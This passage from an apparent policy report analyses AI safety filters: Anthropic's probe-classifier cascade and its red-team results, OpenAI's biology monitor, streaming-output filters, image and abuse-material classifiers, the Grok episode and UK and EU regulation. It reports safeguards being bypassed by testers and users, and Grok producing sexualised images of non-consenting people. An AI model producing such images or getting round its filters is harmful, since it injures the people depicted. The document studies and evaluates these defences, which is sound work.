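Cunningham and colleagues also trained probes without these changes. The probe with neither averaging nor weighting let the most attacks through. Each change helped by itself, and the two together worked best.

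### Combining the two scores

When the probe's score exceeds the first threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller language models. The system then combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −1, the final logit is 1.2, which corresponds to a score of 0.77. If the classifier's logit is −5 instead, the final logit is −0.6 and the score is 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would block the first exchange and allow the second. The classifier can outweigh the probe, but only if it is fairly confident.

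Combining the probe's score with the larger classifier's works better than using the larger classifier alone, because the two make different mistakes. Their scores on the recorded attacks agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers did. Together, they let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of separate classifiers that needed more computation. Weighting the two scores equally worked nearly as well, so the exact weights matter little.

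### What Anthropic measured

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores live conversations without acting on them. Out of every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 to the larger classifier, and the system flagged about 500 for blocking. The block rate, which is the share of all traffic flagged for blocking, rightly or wrongly, was about 0.05%.

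In red-teaming, testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found an approach that worked on all eight questions. The table compares the four designs.

| System | Computing cost (previous filter = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous filter | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
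| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing power is the most convincing result. The final system needs 3.5% as much as the previous filter and less than a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. A provider can hardly still argue that checking every token of every answer takes too much computing power, at least if it has access to its model's activations.

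The improvement in security is less certain because the last rate in the table is based on a single discovery. Skilled testers have still bypassed such filters.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's block rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for an earlier version, so the improvement looks almost eightfold. However, their rebuilt version of the previous filter blocked only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs blocked slightly less than the final one. The figures come from different periods, so some of the variation may reflect changes in what users asked. Even if all the final system's flags were wrong, it would have wrongly stopped no more than one exchange in 2,000.

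These results may not hold for other subjects. Few ordinary conversations resemble instructions for making a nerve agent, so a classifier can flag such instructions without wrongly flagging many harmless conversations. Encouragement to eat too little is much harder to distinguish from normal talk about food.

A classifier's effectiveness also depends on the software around it. During development and testing, Anthropic found that bugs in this software could let attacks through, so it recommends testing the complete system.

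### OpenAI's monitor for biology

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage checks what a conversation is about rather than whether it is harmful. OpenAI describes a set of fast classifiers, some of them probes, that check whether the conversation concerns biology or chemistry. If any of them flags it, the conversation goes to the second stage, a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released for sorting content according to a policy that the developer supplies. It determines which threats on a list, if any, the response falls under, and blocks responses in the high-risk categories. A parallel monitor covers cybersecurity.

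A small classifier can recognise a topic more easily than it can recognise harm. A student's question about how yeast ferments sugar is plainly harmless biology, but a question about growing a microbe might be innocent or dangerous, depending on details that a small classifier could miss. OpenAI's design leaves such distinctions to the more capable model, which takes more computation to run. That model therefore has to check many harmless conversations, and on a website for biology students it might have to check nearly all of them. Anthropic's probe checks for harm from the start, so it can leave the yeast question unflagged.

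For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has added probes that can pause a streamed answer while another check determines whether the content is harmful. It first used them with GPT-5.6, released in July 2026.

The monitor also blocks some laboratory help that the model's refusal training would allow, where that help could be used for either medicine or weapons. Life-science organisations can apply for looser settings, but these still block the most dangerous kinds of help. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. Anthropic combines a probe with a separate classifier for a similar reason.

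SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the best systems on this test refuse over 90% of high-risk requests.

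The SecureBio figures don't show how much the monitor contributed, because they also include refusals by the model itself. They can't be compared with Anthropic's figures either, because Anthropic counted weaknesses that paid attackers found, while SecureBio measured what share of a fixed set of requests the system refused.

A later test does separate the filter's effect from the model's own behaviour. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the successor that OpenAI released in November. SecureBio asked different configurations of the model for help with evading biosecurity screening. An early version rarely refused when the biology classifiers were off, while versions with the full safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests even without the classifiers.

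The filter had made up for a serious gap in the model's refusal training. It had also hidden that gap, since anyone who tested just the finished product would have seen only refusals.

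## Stopping a response while it is being written

A filter that recognises harmful text also has to act before the user reads it. When a service streams its responses, the provider must decide how much text to hold back while the filter works. Holding back more text makes users wait longer but can reduce how much harmful text they see.

### Three designs and their delays

A provider can check the finished response before showing any of it. It can also hold back a short buffer as the response is written, so that users see only text the filter has checked. Or it can show every token immediately, run the filter in parallel and cut the response off when the filter flags it.

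A fast model that needs 10 milliseconds per token writes a 500-token response in 5 seconds, and a slow model that needs 100 milliseconds writes it in 50. In this example, a harmful passage begins at token 301, the filter must process 30 harmful tokens before it flags them, and the buffer holds 20 tokens. The table leaves out the filter's running time.

| Design | Wait for first text, fast model | Wait for first text, slow model | Harmful tokens shown |
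|---|---|---|---|
| Check the finished response | 5 s | 50 s | 0 |
| Hold back 20 tokens | 0.2 s | 2 s | 10 |
| Check in parallel and cut off | 0.01 s | 0.1 s | 30 |

With the buffer, the filter flags the passage at token 330, when the screen shows the text up to token 310. A 30-token buffer would have hidden the whole passage but delayed the start of the response by 0.3 or 3 seconds. After that delay, text appears as fast as the model writes it.

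The user may not have read all the text on the screen. Most adults read about four words a second, or roughly five tokens, while the fast model writes 100 tokens a second. In the parallel design, the filter flags the passage after 3.3 seconds, when the user has probably read fewer than 20 tokens. If the service then removes the response, the user may never read the harmful part, though software that records the stream will have kept it. If the service only stops adding text, the user can still read all 30 harmful tokens.

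Commercial services offer several of these designs. By default, Amazon Web Services (AWS) holds text back while checking it, according to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). In its asynchronous mode, users receive text immediately, and AWS warns that they may see inappropriate content before the scan finishes. This mode also cannot mask sensitive information, presumably because the user has already received it.

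OpenAI's toolkit for adding checks lets text through by default if a check breaks down, but its default is also to complete every check before showing any output. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends this second setting where compliance is critical and describes streaming as "Fast but Less Safe". A provider that switched to streaming might have to explain to a regulator why it ignored that advice.

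### Checking one sentence while the model writes the next

A buffer adds little delay if the model keeps writing while the filter works. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a filter that checks a response sentence by sentence. The model writes the next sentence while the filter checks the current one, and the service releases each sentence only after it passes.

A simulation replayed recorded responses to estimate the delay. The average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model paused for a check after each chunk, the response would finish 576 milliseconds late (16 × 36). If the model kept writing during the checks, the response would finish only 36 milliseconds late, because only the last check would run after the writing ended.

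This works as long as the model takes longer to write a chunk than the filter takes to check one. At 160 tokens per second, the model writes a 10-token chunk in 62.5 milliseconds, which leaves enough time for the check. At 320 tokens per second, a chunk takes about 31 milliseconds, so the model has to wait briefly for nearly every check, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. Checking the finished response once also adds only 36 milliseconds, but the user sees nothing until that check is done.

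The simulation assumed that every check takes the average time. On a busy server some checks would take much longer, and the user would notice pauses.

Stopping early also saves computing power, because the model doesn't write the rest of the response. On five test sets, the filter stopped harmful responses after an average of 5% to 27% of their text.

### Why whole-response classifiers misjudge fragments

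The arithmetic above holds only if the filter can judge an unfinished response. Many classifiers can't do this well, because their developers trained them on complete responses.

A classifier trained on whole responses treats a fragment such as "To lose weight quickly, some people skip breakfast and lunch" as the entire answer. Flagging the fragment would be correct if the answer ended there, but the next words might be "which is dangerous".

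Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. A filter that checks after every token has 500 chances to raise one in a 500-token response, compared with one chance for a filter that checks only the finished response. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the filter would wrongly stop 39% of harmless 500-token responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Scores at neighbouring tokens are closely related, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 0.1%.

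Li and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to classify whole responses, then used it to check responses as they were being written. It wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless responses when it checked them whole and 37% when it checked them token by token, even though the researchers had chosen the most favourable settings for the token-by-token test.

Yu and colleagues found something similar when they ran published classifiers on their own test set, which includes the reasoning that some models write before an answer. Three classifiers designed for whole responses flagged between 45% and 59% of safe responses at some point. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a filter trained to judge unfinished text, flagged about 13%.

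Training on whole responses can also make a filter slow to react. Yu and colleagues trained one version of their filter only on complete responses and another on both complete and partial ones. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, the first version caught 61% of harmful responses within two sentences and the second caught 89%.

Checking a response while it is being written also takes more computing if the classifier starts from the beginning at each check. A classifier that checks a 500-token response this way every 20 tokens processes 6,500 tokens in total, 13 times the length of the response. A classifier can avoid this by storing its earlier calculations, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

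### Labelling individual tokens

One remedy is to train the filter on labels for individual tokens, so that it can detect harmful text in an unfinished response. Li and colleagues did this in June 2025 with a filter called Streaming Content Monitor. It scores each new token based on the request and everything written so far.

Li and colleagues labelled their data automatically, because few people would agree on exactly which words make a response harmful and labelling millions of words by hand would be very expensive. A language model split each response into sentences and labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, a program labelled content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful, and words like "of" and "the" as harmless. In "Skip breakfast to lose weight faster", "breakfast" would count as a harmful word.

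During training, a second scorer judges the response as a whole, and the two sets of scores have to agree. If the response is harmful, at least one of its tokens must be harmful too. Li and colleagues enforce this with an extra penalty:

penalty = −ln(1 − R + R × T)

R is the score for the whole response and T is the highest score of any token in it. If R is 0.9 but T is only 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If T rises to 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.05. Without this penalty, the largest version of the filter caught 92% of harmful responses instead of 97%. The provider removes the second scorer, which rates the whole response, before using the filter, because the response is still being written and can't be scored as a whole.

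The filter ends a response once it has counted k harmful tokens, which need not be next to each other. As k rose in Li and colleagues' tests, recall, the share of harmful responses that the filter stopped, fell from about 99% to 91%. Precision, the share of stopped responses that were harmful, rose from about 84% to 98%. Li and colleagues used k = 4 for their main results. They suggest a low k for children's services, where missing a harmful response is worse, and a higher k for customer service, where false alarms drive people away.

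Because the count of tokens marked harmful never resets, a long harmless response is more likely to reach k and be stopped by mistake. If the filter wrongly marked one harmless token in 500, at random, then with k = 4 it would stop about 2% of harmless 500-token responses but 96% of harmless 4,000-token ones. A provider whose chatbot writes long answers would need to raise k or count only recent tokens.

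### What the score of 0.95 means

Streaming Content Monitor reached a macro F1 score above 0.95 after seeing, on average, the first 18% of a response. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful responses and the F1 for harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the diet chatbot's filter stopped 70 responses, 40 of them harmful, and missed 10 harmful ones. Its F1 is 0.67 for harmful responses and 0.98 for harmless ones, so its macro F1 is 0.82.

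The way Li and colleagues built their data makes the 0.95 less impressive. They kept a harmless response only if the language model had labelled every sentence in it as harmless. They started with 29,564 harmless responses and ended with 16,245. A response that explains a dangerous practice to warn against it could easily contain a sentence that looks harmful by itself, and this step would remove the whole response. A filter is most likely to wrongly stop responses like these. The test set came from the same cleaned collection as the training set, so it probably contained few of them.

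Many of the response labels also came from automated services. Li and colleagues labeled the responses they generated themselves by a majority vote of three existing classifiers, so a high score on these responses partly shows that the new filter agrees with those classifiers. They acknowledge that their word labels may miss subtler kinds of harm, and that the filter may do worse on content the training data doesn't cover.

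The filter did worse when Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on three public sets of responses in *NExT-Guard*. Its F1 for the harmful class averaged 74.5%, compared with about 97% in Li and colleagues' own test. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival filter, but the public sets were also hard for established classifiers that saw the complete response, the best of which averaged 78%.

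A harmful response in Li and colleagues' data has about 400 words, so 18% of it is roughly 75 words, enough for several harmful sentences. The 18% figure also doesn't show where the harm began. Fang and colleagues had people mark the first harmful token in 300 responses and compared it with the point at which each filter stepped in. Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream both tended to act too early, before any harmful text had appeared.

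Stopping a harmful response before the harm begins does no damage in itself, but a filter that does this by reacting to a suspicious word will probably also stop harmless responses that start with the same word.

### Predicting how the response will continue

Another remedy is to train the filter to estimate how a response will continue. Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses such estimates to find where a response becomes harmful. StreamGuard, which the Japanese company SB Intuitions presented in April 2026, uses them directly as training targets.

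The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a method for finding the token where the harm begins in a response already known to be harmful. Several language models write continuations of the response from each token. If at least 85% of the completed texts are unsafe or controversial, the token becomes a candidate. A separate language model then judges the text up to that token, without guessing what follows. The first token that passes both tests is labeled harmful, as is every token after it.

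In use, the filter flags a response only if two tokens in a row look harmful, so a single odd score doesn't stop the response. On standard tests, it scores about two points lower than the version that waits for the whole response.

StreamGuard drops the search for a starting point. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, define the risk of a partial response as the expected harm of its possible continuations:

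V(x, y) = E[H(x, y + z)]

Here x is the user's request, y is the response so far, and z is a possible continuation. H is a score between 0 and 1 that a classifier gives the completed response, and E is the average over all continuations, weighted by their probability.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, because the number of possible continuations is astronomical. Kavumba and colleagues estimate it from a sample of 16:

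V ≈ (H₁ + H₂ + … + H₁₆) ÷ 16

Four language models each write four continuations of the unfinished response. Suppose the response begins "To lose weight quickly, you should". If 4 of the 16 continuations recommend starvation and score 1, while the other 12 score 0, the estimated risk is the average, 0.25. If the response continues "stop eating breakfast and", perhaps 14 of the 16 new continuations will be harmful, and the risk rises to 0.875.

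The sampling happens only during training. The finished filter predicts the average directly, so it produces one score per token without writing any continuations. By default, it acts when two scores in a row exceed 0.5.

The method handles innocent openings well, because an opening such as "You should" has a low risk even in a response that later turns harmful. However, the filter may stop a response that contains nothing harmful yet, because most of its likely continuations are harmful. A user's complaint about such a stop would concern text that was never written. *FreoStream* (2026) also relies on prediction, using a language model to summarise the likely continuation of a partial response.

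### How the two filters compare

Kavumba and colleagues tested both filters on 813 unsafe responses that the Qwen team had published. Human annotators had marked the sentence in which each response first becomes unsafe. A stop counts as on time if it comes before that sentence ends.

| Filter (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
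| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 responses and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64. StreamGuard caught more without raising more false alarms on a separate set of harmless responses that resemble harmful ones, where it wrongly flagged 4.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%.

StreamGuard has a modest advantage. A smaller version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, with 4 billion parameters, did better than the larger one, stopping 91.0% on time and missing 6.3%. Kavumba and colleagues also used a Qwen3Guard classifier to score the sampled continuations, so StreamGuard is likely to miss any kind of harm that the classifier misses.

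The results also depend on which models generate the continuations and how the scores are combined. When Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations from only one small Qwen model, on-time stops fell to 85.9%. When they used the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, on-time stops rose to 95.1%, but the filter wrongly flagged 6.8% of the harmless responses.

The test is easy in one respect, because the harmful sentence comes first in 91% of the examples. Few of the responses are therefore like the meal plan, in which two sound paragraphs come before the bad advice. A filter could also do well by judging the request and flagging the response as soon as it begins.

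Other tests gave less favourable results. On WildGuardTest, Yu and colleagues found that the larger Qwen3Guard-Stream caught only 53% of harmful responses within two sentences and 67% within six. The Qwen team found harm much harder to detect when the text included a model's reasoning, with the filter detecting it within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

### Whether the filter keeps pace

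A filter that checks every token has to work at least as fast as the model writes. Kavumba and colleagues express this as a ratio:

ρ = time per filter decision ÷ time per generated token

Both times were measured on Nvidia H100 chips. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 9.8 milliseconds per token, and one with 70 billion took 99.2. These speeds almost exactly match those of the fast and slow models in the earlier example. The table shows the smallest and largest of the seven StreamGuard filters timed.

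| Filter | Time per decision | ρ with the small model | ρ with the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion parameters | 2.4 ms | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 8 billion parameters | 9.5 ms | 0.97 | 0.10 |

If ρ is below 1, the filter finishes checking each token before the model has written the next. The user may see the token that triggered the flag, but not the one after it. A one-token buffer would hide the flagged token too.

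If ρ is above 1, the filter is still working when the next token appears. To estimate how many extra tokens are shown, Kavumba and colleagues round ρ up and subtract 1, so a ratio of 2.5 means two extra tokens. This assumes the filter can start on each token as soon as the model writes it. A filter that has to finish each token before starting the next builds up a backlog. If it needs 15 milliseconds per token and the model needs 10, the filter finishes token 300 after 4.5 seconds, when the model has already written 450. It can catch up only by checking several tokens at once or by making the model wait.

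At a ratio of 0.97, the filter barely keeps pace with the model. The measurements are averages from a test with one filter and one model, and a burst of traffic could easily slow the filter enough to push the ratio above 1. With the large model, the same filter could become ten times slower and still keep pace.

A filter that keeps pace can still be slow to recognise harm. In the example at the start of this section, the filter needed 30 harmful tokens before it flagged the response. The parallel design would show those 30 tokens even if each decision took no time. For a filter with a ratio below 1, a better classifier or a longer buffer will reduce exposure far more than faster chips.

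### Voice services

People talking to each other usually reply within a fraction of a second, so a voice assistant that stays silent for 2 seconds seems slow or broken. A 20-token buffer adds 2 seconds with the slow model but only 0.2 seconds with the fast one, which most callers would tolerate.

Once the assistant starts talking, the provider gains time to check the rest of the response. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 0.3 seconds per token, so even the slow model writes three times as fast as the assistant talks. After 10 seconds of speech, the model is almost 90 tokens ahead. The provider can start with a short buffer and let it grow without adding any silence, which gives the filter more context for each decision. The filter is still weakest on the opening words, so a provider could begin with a fixed phrase while the first check runs.

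This works only if the service writes text first and then turns it into speech. Some models produce sound directly, so there may be no text to check in advance. Yu and colleagues tested their filter only on text, and they point out that harmful content in audio can lack clear sentence boundaries. A voice service also can't take back what the user has heard, whereas a chatbot can remove a paragraph the user hasn't reached.

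### Small providers

A small company often rents both its model and its filter, so each check requires sending text to another company's computers and waiting for the result. If the round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the user sees about five extra tokens from a fast model with the parallel design. That lag stays constant as long as the filter service can handle several checks at once.

The number of checks may matter more than the lag. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets a default interval of 50 characters between checks. A 500-token response in English has about 2,000 characters, so it needs 40 checks at that interval and 4 at an interval of 500 characters. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the manual for a product that passes traffic between an application and a model, describes the same trade-off, in which a smaller buffer leads to faster rejection but may require more calls to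 the filter.

For a small provider whose chatbot gives short answers, the best design is probably to check the finished response before showing it. A fast model writes a 100-token answer in 1 second, so users wait only briefly. The provider pays for one check instead of several, can use an ordinary classifier trained on whole responses, and shows only text that has passed the filter. The case for streaming is much stronger when answers are long or the model is slow.

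### What a legal time limit could specify

China's rules require providers to stop illegal content "promptly" once they discover it. If a regulator replaced that word with a limit in seconds, the limit would allow more harmful text on faster services, and the amount would grow as models became faster. In one second, a slow model writes 10 tokens and a fast model writes 100, which is a whole paragraph.

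It would be better to limit how much harmful text a user can see. Sentences are a more practical unit for this than tokens, because different models divide the same text into different tokens. People also often disagree about the exact token at which a response becomes harmful, so the Qwen team asked its annotators to mark sentences instead. It still had to discard the responses on which the annotators disagreed.

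A rule could require a filter to stop a set share of the harmful responses in a prescribed test before the first harmful sentence ends. The test should include many responses that turn harmful late. The rule would also need to limit false alarms, as any rule that requires a minimum recall does. A provider whose filter was too slow for streaming could instead check each full response before showing it, which would meet the deadline for every harmful response the filter catches.

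Time limits do make sense once the filter has raised a flag. Stopping the response then requires no judgement about content, so the rule can strictly forbid the service from showing new text after the flag arrives. An auditor could check this by comparing the time of the flag with the time the service last sent text.

The rule also needs to cover checks that don't finish. An example configuration in API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* gives the filter 2 seconds and blocks output if the check fails. With a buffer, the user would wait up to 2 seconds, but in the parallel design a fast model could show 200 unchecked tokens in that time. A sensible rule would let providers choose their own time-out but require them to stop showing new text once a set amount, perhaps two sentences, is unchecked.

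## Checking generated images, video and sound

Checking finished pictures avoids most of the timing problems of streamed text, but a picture often doesn't contain the facts that make it illegal. The same nude image may be legal or illegal, depending on who is in it and whether that person consented.

### Where an image service can intervene

If a user uploads a photo of a woman in a winter coat and writes "Dress her for the beach", the provider can check the request, the photo, the new image as the model generates it, and the finished image.

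Checking the request takes the least computing power, because a text filter can do it before the image model starts. The filter would catch "take her clothes off", but a request for beachwear is harder to judge, because most people who ask for it mean no harm and the words don't show the woman's age or whether she is a real person. Users can also replace a forbidden word with a description.

A classifier that examines the uploaded photo can estimate how old the person looks and how much of the body is uncovered, but it can't tell what the user wants done with the photo. The provider will therefore do better to judge the photo and the request together, much as Anthropic's exchange classifier does with a response and its request. The provider could then refuse requests to put anyone who might be a child in beachwear.

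Many image models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of several dozen steps. The service can check the half-finished picture with a filter, or the model's activations with a probe, and stop before the picture is complete. Stopping early saves computing power, but the early steps contain only rough shapes and colours, while faces and other details emerge late. A company that rents its image model usually can't check these steps.

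A classifier has the most information when it checks the finished picture. It can then detect nudity that the user requested in disguised terms or never requested. The EU ban forbids edits that expose more of the body, and an editing service can check for these by comparing the result with the upload.

Video takes more work to check than a single image because a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second contains 240 images. A provider that checks one frame per second examines only 10 of them and would miss half a second of nudity about half the time. Checking every frame avoids skipping such scenes but takes 24 times as much computing and creates many more chances for a false alarm.

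A provider can check generated speech by transcribing it and running a text filter on the transcript, but the transcript leaves out tone, sounds other than words, and whose voice it is.

### Hash matching and its limits

Online services commonly find known child abuse images by hash matching. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it matches only exact copies, whereas a perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture does.

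A simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to a 16 by 16 grid of grey squares, then records a 1 for each square brighter than the median and a 0 for each of the others. The resulting 256 digits are the picture's fingerprint. Saving the picture again at lower quality might flip a dozen digits, while two unrelated pictures typically differ in about 128. A service that treats up to 30 differences as a match would recognise the degraded copy and rarely confuse it with another picture. The service needs only a list of fingerprints, not the illegal images themselves.

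Matching files against a database of known images can't detect newly made material that nobody has added yet. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes one such scan, which border officers use to search phones for files in a police database. The database holds millions of files, and a scan takes about 15 seconds.

Hash matching cannot recognise a newly generated picture, because the picture's fingerprint is not yet on any list. Even the same request, sent twice, normally produces two pictures with different fingerprints. An image service can still use hash matching to reject known abuse images that users upload for editing, to remove such images from its training data, or to block a generated picture after someone has reported it. To detect harmful content in a new picture, the service needs a classifier trained on examples.

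In November 2026, Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, finalised rules requiring large platforms to look for child abuse images that nobody has seen or fingerprinted before. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that this duty covers only content that users share publicly, and that the rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. The rules apply to sharing images, so an image may already exist by the time a platform detects it.

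### Classifiers for child abuse images

Training a classifier to detect child abuse images is difficult because the images are illegal to possess. A provider can instead train two classifiers on legal pictures, one to detect sexual content and one to estimate apparent age, and block any picture that both flag. If each catches 95% of what it should and their errors are independent, together they catch about 90% of child abuse images.

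Apparent age is probably harder to judge. If an age classifier's errors followed a bell curve and about two thirds of its estimates fell within 3 years of the true age, it would classify 17-year-olds as adults 37% of the time. If the provider treated everyone with an estimated age under 25 as a possible child, the classifier would miss only 0.4% of 17-year-olds, but the service would also block legal images of 63% of 24-year-olds. A person invented by the model has no true age, so the provider can judge only by appearance.

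These figures are invented, because few published studies measure how often filters for generated images make errors, and even fewer cover video. Commercial services rarely publish their error rates. Researchers can share a test set of text and compare filters on it, but nobody can lawfully publish a test set of child abuse images.

### Consent and identity

Even a better classifier cannot determine from a photo whether the person shown agreed to it, because a photo taken with consent can be identical to one taken without it. Consent also applies to a particular use, and a person can withdraw it later without any change to the picture.

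Identity is only slightly easier to establish. The best evidence is usually what the user supplied, such as a name in the request or an uploaded photo. A provider can also compare faces with a library of famous people, which protects politicians and actors but not private people, such as a classmate whose photo a teenager uploads.

A provider that doesn't want to block all realistic nudity can verify the person in the picture instead of questioning the user. For example, it could match that person's face in a live video to the uploaded photo, check their age on an identity document, and store a record of what they agreed to. These checks are much stronger than the checkbox Mantzarlis found on nudifier sites, though somebody could still pressure a victim into recording the video.

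A service that imitates voices can ask the speaker to read out a random sentence, then compare the recording with the voice sample. This check stops someone who has only an old voicemail from the victim, but may not stop someone who already has a good imitation from another service.

The UK is considering similar duties for published pornography. Sections 108 to 110 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* require the government to review, within a year of the Act's passing, how internet services should verify the age and consent of the people shown. Ministers may then impose such duties by regulation, including duties that apply when someone withdraws consent.

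### What happened with Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now belongs to SpaceX. It has an account on Musk's social network X, where users can ask it to alter a photo and it posts the result publicly. X gained a new image-editing feature in late December 2025 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). Users soon found that the feature would undress people in photos.

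Image generation with Grok grew rapidly after 31 December, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X from that day to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 in the nine days before. The count covers all of Grok's images, not just the sexual ones. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

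On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still let anyone generate images for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A paywall reduces the number of users and ties each request to a payment, but it doesn't check content.

In mid-January, X announced measures to stop users from editing photos of people into explicit images. Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. X blocked some requests only in certain countries. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* calls this plainly inadequate, because someone outside the UK can make a fake image of a woman in Britain that can circulate there within minutes, and users can disguise their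 location. The essay concludes that X should apply the same restrictions worldwide and control what the model generates in the first place.

Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round five days later. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance.

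In 31 of the 45 successful prompts in the first round, the reporters had stated that the person was vulnerable or that the pictures would humiliate them. The text alone, without the photo, was therefore clear grounds for a filter to block these requests. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. This suggests that adequate safeguards were already available, which matters for the EU's "state of the art" standard.

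The EU ban doesn't cover every sexualised picture, so some of the images may fall outside it. The test also measured Grok as a whole, so it doesn't show which safeguards were missing and which failed.

In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. Hosting old images and generating new ones are different failures, and a provider needs to prevent both.

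*Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the company's statement that users deliberately broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it acted promptly to tighten those safeguards. This may be true of some users, but it fits poorly with the Reuters test, in which reporters told Grok that the people pictured had not consented and often got the pictures anyway.

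### Where the official inquiries stand

Almost a year later, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission has reached a decision. Ofcom opened its case on 12 January 2026. On 3 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, it determined that xAI was outside its powers in this case, so it is investigating X but not xAI, which developed the image generator. It also announced that it would test Grok on X in February and March, using its own accounts and devices.

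On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and the related complaints procedures. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom had found that some unverified accounts could open pornography, but that this was not directly related to the reports about Grok and X had corrected it. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

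The European Commission is investigating X under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

The UK's data protection regulator and French prosecutors have also opened inquiries. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and related companies on 23 November 2026, alleging that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. No court has ruled on those allegations yet.

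### Testing when the output is a crime

UK law prohibits making, possessing or distributing child abuse images, including AI-generated ones, so a tester who gets a service to produce one has created illegal material. Holyrood's *UK Government introduces law to tackle AI child abuse images* explains that developers can be criminally liable even if they make the images to test safety.

Developers can lawfully test some parts of the system. They can send requests to the text filter with the image generator disconnected, or test the age and nudity classifiers separately on legal pictures. They can also ask a body that lawfully holds abuse images to run the classifier and return only the scores. But these tests don't show whether the complete service would produce an illegal image. Anthropic's experience with text filters suggests this gap is serious, because bugs in the software around those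 filters let attacks through.

Adult volunteers can consent to the use of their photos in tests, but children can't, so testing the whole service requires an exception in criminal law.

Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, allow UK ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences. These include making or possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography and creating fake intimate images of adults. The defence can cover testing whether a tool can produce such material and investigating whether somebody built or adapted the tool for that purpose.

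The regulations can attach conditions to each authorisation, let ministers suspend or withdraw it, charge fees, and make breaching the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The images remain illegal for everyone else. The two sections don't authorise anyone by themselves, so a developer would still risk prosecution until regulations were made and it was itself authorised under them.

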